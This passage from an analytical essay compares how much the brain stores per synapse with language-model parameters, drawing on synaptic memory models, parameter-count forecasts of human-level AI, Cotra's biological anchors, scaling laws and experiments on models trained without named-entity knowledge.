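Going from 10,000 neurons to 16 billion raises ln *L* from 9.2 to 23.5, so the guaranteed storage per connection falls only 2.6-fold. The constant *C* matters more. It is at most 1/256 when neurons fire half the time, so the proof guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per connection in a network of 10,000 neurons, far below the one bit for repeated learning. But both figures are lower bounds, and a network that learns in a single pass may store much more.

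In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) estimated the storage capacity of a network whose synapses are either on or off. A pattern of activity counts as stored if the network stays in that pattern once it is there. The network can store at most 0.083 bits per synapse if it is shown each pattern once, and at most 0.69 bits, more than eight times as much, if it is shown the patterns many times. Dubreuil and colleagues describe the lower capacity as a trade-off for being able to learn continuously.

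Those figures apply to infinitely large networks in which each pattern activates only a tiny share of the neurons. If every pattern activates a fixed share, such as a tenth, the bits per synapse fall to zero as the network grows. Networks of realistic size reached only 20 to 40% of the theoretical capacity for single exposures, or 0.017 to 0.033 bits per synapse. That is about a hundredth of the two bits per parameter, but learning each pattern only once accounts for just a factor of eight or nine of the difference. The rest comes from on-off synapses and the network's finite size.

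### Synapses with limited strength

The loss from learning in sequence can be much larger than this if old memories fade quickly. Network models of the 1980s let synapses strengthen without limit, and their memory capacity was proportional to the number of synapses. In the early 1990s, a team led by the physicist Daniel Amit tried to build such a network into an electronic chip, where connections have a limited range of strengths. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) reports that new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store practically nothing.

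Fusi explains the problem with a synapse that is either strong or weak. Each new memory resets it with probability *q*, and a reset erases whatever the synapse recorded before. A memory initially changes a share *q* of the synapses. After *t* further memories, the share that still records it is

*q*(1 − *q*)*ᵗ* ≈ *q* e^(−*qt*)

A larger *q* makes memories stronger at first but also makes them fade sooner. Fusi and Abbott showed in 2007 that giving each synapse *m* levels of strength raises the number of memories by a factor of at most *m*². Bartol and colleagues distinguished 26 sizes of synapse in rats, which would put the limit at a factor of 676.

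The table shows how the number of memories grows with the number of synapses, *N*, using formulas from Fusi's *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017). The last column applies the formulas to 100 trillion synapses, for which ln *N* is about 32. It leaves out their constant factors, so only very large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Kind of synapse | Memories grow in proportion to | Result for 100 trillion synapses |
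|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strength | *N* | 100 trillion |
| On-off, changes easily | ln *N* | 32 |
| 26 levels of strength | 26² × ln *N* | 22,000 |
| On-off, changes rarely | √*N* | 10 million |
| Cascade: harder to change after repeated strengthening or weakening | √*N* / ln *N* | 300,000 |
| Bidirectional cascade: several linked processes, fast and slow | *N* / ln *N* | 3 trillion |

A memory in these models is a pattern of changes across all the synapses, and it may contain many bits, so the last column doesn't count facts. Fusi assumes one new memory a minute, a rate he calls arbitrary. At that rate, a brain made of easily changed on-off synapses would remember about the last half hour, and one whose synapses have 26 levels of strength would remember about the last two weeks.

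Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, designed the synapse in the last row. They compare it to a chain of beakers joined by tubes, with each beaker twice as large as the one before and each tube narrower. The level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse. A new memory adds or removes liquid there, and the change slowly spreads along the chain. The large beakers then pull the first one back towards its earlier level, so an old memory can survive many new ones. The number of beakers needed grows only with the logarithm of how long memories must last. Benna and Fusi calculate that, for a human brain, this would extend capacity almost ten million times beyond that of earlier models of complex synapses. Capacity drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are not balanced.

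The theory therefore allows almost any answer. If synapses were simple, a brain would need an enormous number of them to remember anything for long, and the gap with language models would be expected. If they work like Benna and Fusi's, the loss compared with unlimited synapses is a factor of about 32. Fusi considers simple synapses unrealistic partly because people remember many details for years after one exposure. Anyone who accepts that reasoning can't also use simple synapses to explain why people remember so little. The biology also favours complex synapses, since a synapse contains over 1,000 kinds of protein and fewer than a tenth receive signals directly. To test this more directly, Benna and Fusi propose strengthening and weakening a synapse at random about 1,000 times and measuring how slowly the effect of each change fades.

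Other results suggest that overwriting is less damaging in a real brain than the simplest rows imply. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* calculates that synapses with a few fixed strengths store about as much as unlimited ones, provided that the number of synapses per neuron stays below a threshold. Neurons in the brain have close to that number. The brain can also move memories from quick-changing regions to slower ones, which *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation* (Roxin and Fusi, 2013) found makes them last longer, in proportion to the number of regions. Neurons also replay past events during sleep, so a person may get many exposures from one experience.

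*Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* describes a newer model in which each synapse settles into one of two states at a single speed, and its capacity still grows more slowly than the network. The paper suggests that several speeds might make capacity grow almost in proportion to the network, as Benna and Fusi found.

Learning new facts can damage a language model's memory of old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and then on new people, which quickly damaged what the models knew about the original ones. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models forget less, which suggests that spare parameters would offer some protection. A method that taught a nearly full network new facts one after another, without losing the old ones, would show that spare room isn't necessary.

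### Noise and running costs

Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so the brain may have to store each value in many of them, about 145 if it needs the precision that Bartol and colleagues measured. The alternative is fewer synapses that are larger and more reliable.

When space is limited, a brain can store more in many small synapses than in a few large ones. A noisy value carries at most ½ log₂(1 + *S*) bits, where *S* is the ratio of signal to noise. Suppose that *S* is proportional to a synapse's volume. A synapse with a ratio of 15 can then hold two bits, while 15 synapses with a ratio of 1 can hold 7.5 bits in the same total volume. *Optimal Information Storage in Noisy Synapses under Resource Constraints* (Varshney, Sjöström and Chklovskii, 2006) makes an argument of this type, with brain volume as the scarce resource.

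A brain designed this way would store little in each synapse because that lets it store more per unit of volume. But this argument has limits, because every synapse needs some minimum of machinery. Storing only Landauer's 0.00001 bits per synapse would require noise about 70,000 times as strong as the signal. That much noise is hard to reconcile with the close match in size that Bartol and colleagues found between paired synapses.

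The size of a synapse is also a poor guide to what the brain can read from it. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer could inspect the strength and location of every synapse directly, but a real network has to retrieve its memories through the activity of neurons. Fusi also treats capacities calculated for an ideal observer as upper limits.

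Spare synapses could also let a brain recall a memory from a poor cue, such as a few notes of a song. In the models that Fusi reviews, the strength of the weakest cue that still works is inversely proportional to the memory's signal-to-noise ratio. If synapses can grow stronger without limit, that ratio grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many synapses allow a cue ten times weaker. To make use of 200,000 times more synapses than storage requires, the brain would have to work with cues about 450 times weaker than an efficient network needs. Some extra tolerance is surely useful, but it is hard to see why a brain would need that much.

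Memory may not need many connections to be robust. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* (Iatropoulos, Gerstner and Brea, 2025) presents an algorithm that stores memories with the greatest possible resistance to noise and removes connections in the process. That fits the heavy loss of synapses during childhood. Pruning also saves space and energy, which a synapse uses even if it stores nothing useful. If people who lose more synapses while growing up remembered just as reliably, resistance to noise would be a poor explanation for why the brain keeps the rest.

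### Which explanations are large enough?

Each limit on capacity accounts for one or two powers of ten of the gap, and together they could account for more. In a network of realistic size, on-off synapses that learn each pattern once store about 0.025 bits each, 80 times less than a parameter. Setting aside half of the cortex for the senses and movement doubles that factor, and using 145 synapses to hold each value multiplies it by another 145. The product is about 23,000, within a factor of nine of the full gap of 200,000. This estimate is too high, however, because the models with on-off synapses already allow for imprecise storage, so it counts part of the noise twice. A combined factor of a few hundred to a few thousand is more likely.

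The need to learn from few examples could explain the whole gap without such multiplication. A learner with far more connections than data, such as Hinton's network for reading digits, stores little in each connection however well it learns. It is uncertain whether the brain keeps so many synapses because they speed up learning, since nobody has shown that the benefit continues at anything like this ratio. The only other explanation that could cover the whole gap is that other skills use the synapses, but those skills would have to take up nearly all of them, and the anatomy doesn't show that they do.

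If people remember 1,000 times more than Landauer's tests detected, the extra synapses needed to learn in sequence and tolerate noise could explain the rest of the gap.

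## Should forecasts of human-level AI use the brain's synapse count?

The brain's synapse count is a poor guide to when AI will match people. Forecasts based on it, known as parameter-count anchors, place human-level AI at about 100 trillion parameters. Since 2021, models have become far more capable while staying far below that size. The storage comparison also suggests that a small fraction of 100 trillion parameters could hold everything a person knows, though human-level ability may require more than storing knowledge.

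### When models were supposed to reach 100 trillion parameters

The idea has no obvious single author. Hinton came close to it in 2020 when he called for a massive increase in scale. In August 2021 the chip maker Cerebras used the comparison to promote a new system. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told VentureBeat (2021) that the system would enable "brain-scale neural networks with 120 trillion parameters". Cerebras loosely compared parameters with the brain's 100 trillion synapses, according to TechRadar's *The world’s largest chip is creating AI networks*. In the company's announcement, quoted by Future Timeline (2021), Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory said that for language models "insights scale directly with parameters".

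Feldman also said that models had grown 1,000-fold in two years. At that pace, models would have gone from one trillion parameters in 2021 to 100 trillion by the end of 2022. He told *Wired* that, from talking to OpenAI, he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters (*A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). In a thread titled *Rumor* on OpenAI's forum, users replied that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had contradicted this in a question-and-answer session. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. Meyer (2024) cites reported figures of 1 to 1.8 trillion parameters, so Feldman's number was probably 55 to 100 times too high.

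The best-known date comes from a profile of Hinton in TIME (9 October 2023), which estimated that, at the rate models were growing, AI systems might have 100 trillion connections in less than five years, or by autumn 2028. A reader could easily conclude that such a system would equal a person, because the estimate came soon after Hinton's remark that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big", but TIME did not claim this.

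The estimate was reasonable at the time. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, models had grown tenfold in under three years, and at that pace they would have reached 100 trillion around the end of 2027, but growth then slowed.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Share of 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 0.0015% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1 to 1.8 trillion (reported) | 1 to 1.8% |
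| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8% |

To meet TIME's date, the largest model with a published size would have to grow 36-fold in about two years. Models of undisclosed size may be closer to 100 trillion parameters. Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion, continued growth at the rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 would reach 100 trillion in about 2036. It would do so before autumn 2028 only if GPT-4 was at the bottom of its reported range and GPT-5.5 is at the top of Li's, at about 15 trillion.

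### Three premises

A parameter-count anchor needs three things to be true:

1. One synapse does the work of one parameter.
2. A model's ability rises with its number of parameters.
3. The brain uses its synapses as efficiently as a model uses its parameters.

The storage comparison mainly undermines the third. Half a billion parameters could hold Landauer's billion bits, and 500 billion would be enough even if people remember 1,000 times that much. If a human-level AI needed only stored knowledge, developers would have built large enough models years ago.

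That conclusion is too strong. In 2020, GPT-3 could store about 350 billion bits, but it could not do most of the work that people do. A forecaster who replaced 100 trillion parameters with half a billion would repeat the mistake of treating memory size as a measure of ability.

The other premises can fail in either direction:

| What may be wrong with the premises | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
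| A synapse is worth several parameters, because its timing and wiring also hold information | Later |
| Many synapses do work that an AI does not need, or never learn anything | Earlier |
| Ability also depends on training data, so adding parameters is not enough | Later |
| Better training gets the same ability from smaller models | Earlier |
| The brain stores much less per synapse than a model stores per parameter | Earlier |
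| The brain needs its spare synapses to learn from few examples, and a human-level AI must learn that way too | Little change, or later |

The last row gives the best reason to use the synapse count. A machine that learned from single exposures, as people do, might need a similar surplus of connections. Nobody has shown that it would, and current models partly avoid the problem by taking in new information through the prompt.

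The errors point both ways and some are very large, so 100 trillion is neither a minimum nor a maximum. It could be right only if the errors happened to cancel out.

### Why developers stopped adding parameters alone

Until 2022 most developers used extra computing power mainly to train larger models. OpenAI researchers had recommended this in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. By their formula, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

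Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that, to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation, model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. By their estimates, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

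They then trained Chinchilla to check the result against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model a quarter of Gopher's size could be trained on over four times as much text with a similar amount of computation.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
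| Tokens per parameter | 1 | 20 |
| Training operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters, though it was smaller than both. This was direct evidence against the simple form of the second premise.

By the same rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens, about 130 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is only about 300 trillion tokens. Training such a model would also be unaffordable. SemiAnalysis calculated that training a dense model on Nvidia's A100 chips would cost about $300 million with 1 trillion parameters and about $30 billion with 10 trillion. The cost rises a hundredfold for a tenfold increase in size because the text has to grow too, so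 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3 trillion. Newer chips are much cheaper per operation, but the cost would still rise by the same ratio.

Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's ratio as well, because it minimises only the cost of training. A company also pays each time someone uses the model, and a small model is cheaper to run. Meta therefore trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That is over 90 times Chinchilla's ratio, and the extra training improved the model.

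Mixture-of-experts designs let a model's total parameter count grow without a matching rise in computation. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so its main training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 31 times as many. The largest open models reached 2.8 trillion parameters this way, which is another reason why the total is a poor measure of the computation used to train a model.

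Since 2024 developers have also put much more computation into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and into letting models reason at length before they answer. These methods make a model more capable without adding parameters.

### What Cotra's report assumed about size

The most detailed forecast based on the brain uses computation as its main measure. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She treated computation as more fundamental than parameter count because it allows comparisons between very different kinds of program.

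She considered six hypotheses, each tying training to something in biology. The three neural-network hypotheses differ in how long the model must work on a task before anyone can judge the result, from seconds to years. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition.

| Hypothesis | Parameters assumed | Median training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short tasks | About 300 trillion | 10³¹ |
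| Neural network, medium tasks | About 300 trillion | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long tasks | About 300 trillion | 10³⁸ |
| Genome | About 0.75 billion | 3 × 10³³ |
| Human lifetime | None | 10²⁸ |
| Evolution | None | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's figure of 300 trillion parameters is close to the brain's synapse count, but she derived it from an estimate of the brain's computing speed. She took that speed to be about 10¹⁵ operations per second and multiplied it by ten, assuming that AI designs would be less efficient. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per second per parameter, or between 10 trillion and 100,000 trillion parameters. She chose a central ratio of about 30, which gives the 300 trillion figure.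 Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a widely read summary, uses a ratio of 10 and so gives 1,000 trillion, about three times Cotra's figure.

Synapses do play a small part in Cotra's range of 0.1 to 10. One of her reasons for the range is that each synapse handles a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second, so a parameter that resembled a synapse would work at a similar rate. Her other reasons, the speeds at which people speak, read and react, don't depend on that analogy.

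The genome hypothesis is an extreme version of the idea that few parameters are enough. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and evolution produced the brain by searching over genomes, not over individual synapses. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon copy this by building a model with so few parameters. Such a model would do millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and she thought designing one would require a far better understanding of how the genome builds a brain.

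Model size still matters to her results, because larger models need more training data. Her formula for the neural-network and genome hypotheses is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the number of operations for each second of the model's experience and *H* is the length in seconds of one practice task. The rest, *K* × *P*^α, is the number of tasks a model with *P* parameters has to practise, and Cotra puts α at about 0.8 for long tasks. Suppose that human-level AI needs 3 trillion parameters instead of 300 trillion, and that *F* falls in proportion. The model then needs a hundredth of the computation per second and about a fortieth of the data, so training takes about 4,000 times less computation.

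A factor of 4,000 moves the forecast date by less than a decade, because the computation available for training grows so fast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of the forecast, reports that Cotra's model assumed effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips. Growing by a factor of 4,000 takes six and a half years at the assumed rate and three and a half at the actual rate.

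The review attributes the error mainly to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30%. She based that figure largely on one study of image classifiers and said it was the part of the model she had researched least. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, but when John Crox reran a later version of the model with measured growth rates, it gave 2030. The review also finds that keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized model with tasks of hours to days barely changes the estimates. This is good evidence that the growth rates matter more than the choice of anchor, but it doesn't show that 2030 is right, because the review tests that date by comparing it with current opinion.

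Current models allow a more direct check on how well brain size predicts ability. Cotra wrote in 2020 that her framework predicted models "substantially less 'capable' than mice" and somewhat more capable than bees, and she saw no obvious conflict with the models of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters and does roughly two operations with each per token. At five tokens per second, a normal reading pace, that is about 10¹² operations per second, which is what Cotra's figures imply for a mouse brain. A mouse is much better than a language model at crossing a field and avoiding predators, but it can't write a computer program. So the amount of computation a brain does is also a weak guide to which tasks a model using the same amount can do.

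### Facts outside the model

A model that can look facts up may not need the parameters to store them. DeepMind's RETRO, a language model announced in 2021, searched a database of 2 trillion tokens while it predicted text. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted a standard collection of text about as well as GPT-3 did with 175 billion.

In June 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, took the idea further by describing a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that trades as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for ability. It would run all the time on a personal computer and use tools heavily. In his example, the core wouldn't store the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look up the date.

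On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that October, Karpathy guessed that within perhaps 20 years, a very good core might need only about a billion parameters. He argued that today's models are large because web text is mostly junk and they use most of their capacity to memorize it, so better training text would leave more room for what he called cognitive work. He also suggested that people's poor memory helps them by forcing them to learn general patterns. His guess is compatible with the storage figures, since a billion parameters could hold 2 billion bits, twice Landauer's estimate for a person. But no one has built such a core, and the argument depends on separating general ability from facts more cleanly than anyone has yet managed.

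Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming computer of the time could run a human-level AI at human speed. The estimate covers running the AI, not training it, and assumes that someone has invented the necessary algorithm and that developers have spent several years refining it. The graphics card he had in mind has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or one parameter for every 2,000 synapses in the brain.

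Whether that is enough depends on how much a person remembers. The card's 24 gigabytes are 192 billion bits, nearly 200 times Landauer's estimate. If people remember a trillion bits, the card could hold only about a fifth of that, even if every bit stored knowledge. The computer could keep the rest on a disk, as long as the AI rarely needed all of it at once.

Experiments have begun to test the separation directly. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which a program had replaced names, such as those of people, places and organisations, with labels like PERSON184. Each name kept the same label throughout a document but not across documents. A model could therefore learn how sentences about a president work without learning anything about Barack Obama. The program missed 10 to 13% of the names, and the researchers left numbers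 and dates in place.

The researchers trained pairs of models with the same design and the same amount of text, one on the original text and one on the version without names. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Without supporting text, the nameless models did about as badly as chance on factual questions. The researchers then gave both models passages that a search program found in Wikipedia.

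| Test with retrieved passages | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |

For models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gain is 20 to 26% on the two question-answering tests and 6% on FEVER. The nameless models also declined to answer more often, 19% of the time on Natural Questions compared with 11%. A plausible reason for the gain is that an ordinary model sometimes relies on its memory instead of the passage it is given.

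The experiment shows that a small model can lose nearly all its knowledge of named things and still do well on reading tests. It gives little evidence that a model with fewer facts can be smaller, because most comparisons were between models with the same number of parameters. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with little of this knowledge did beat an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model on four of five reading tests, but the two had different designs, and the ordinary 1.7-billion model also beat the larger one on one of the tests. The researchers trained on at most 20 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and trained each model further on examples from every test. Finding an answer in a passage is also much easier than most of the reasoning a human-level AI would have to do.

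### Knowledge as an aid to reasoning

The opposing view is that people and models reason well partly because they know a lot, so moving knowledge out of the model would weaken its reasoning. Someone who has never heard of a theorem won't think of searching for it. Looking things up also takes time, and a person can quickly combine two facts only if they remember both.

Some of the best evidence comes from studies of people. In 1988 the psychologists Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie gave schoolchildren the same written account of half an inning of baseball and tested how well they understood it. Poor readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than good readers who knew little about it. This suggests that a supplied passage wouldn't fully replace background knowledge for the nameless models either.

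The 2023 paper on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, reported a larger effect. Specialists answered 65% of the questions in their own field correctly. Skilled people from other fields, most of whom had doctorates or were working towards them, got 34%, although they could use the web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Access to nearly all published facts thus did very little to help people who lacked the specialists' training.

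Both results are about people, and a model with good search tools may read far more in half an hour than a person could. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning is a general skill to which facts can be added as needed.

Small models complicate this picture. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, was trained largely on text that other models had written to teach reasoning. It scored 56% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, while GPT-4o, which has much broader knowledge, scored 51%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%, partly because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was unsure about. Phi-4 had still learned enough chemistry and physics to do well on GPQA, but very few of the names and dates needed for trivia questions.

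This suggests the two sides are talking about different kinds of knowledge. Specialists need the concepts and methods of their field, and a model apparently needs to store those too. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues found something similar when they traced which training documents had most influenced two models' answers. The influential documents often contained the answer when the question was factual, but for mathematical reasoning they mostly showed how to solve problems of the same type. Birth dates and founding years seem to contribute little to reasoning, so a developer could probably move them out of the model without hurting its reasoning much. Concepts and methods are much harder to move, but they may take up far less room, since the same few thousand apply to many problems.

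It is unknown how far a model can shrink by leaving out arbitrary facts. Phi-4 has 14 times as many parameters as Karpathy's figure of one billion, and it is far behind the best models of 2026. Nobody seems to have trained two versions of a large model, one with arbitrary facts and one without, and compared them on long, difficult tasks. That experiment would do more to answer the question than any comparison with the brain.

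### What the parameter count does predict

The number of parameters still helps predict how many obscure facts a model knows. Scores on Li's quiz rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata. The parameter count also determines how much memory the model needs to run, and the share of parameters that is active determines most of the computation per token.

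Parameter count is a much weaker guide to reasoning than to stored knowledge. According to Li's account of the Densing Law, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 2023 model ten times larger on MMLU. Within one generation, larger models usually do reason better, but training data, reinforcement learning and time spent thinking can outweigh a large difference in size.

If Li's line extends that far, a model with 10 trillion parameters should score about nine points higher on his quiz than an otherwise similar one with 2.8 trillion. The parameter count would give forecasters little help in predicting whether the larger model could run a research project or do an accountant's job, and knowing that it was a tenth of the commonly quoted synapse count would not improve their predictions.
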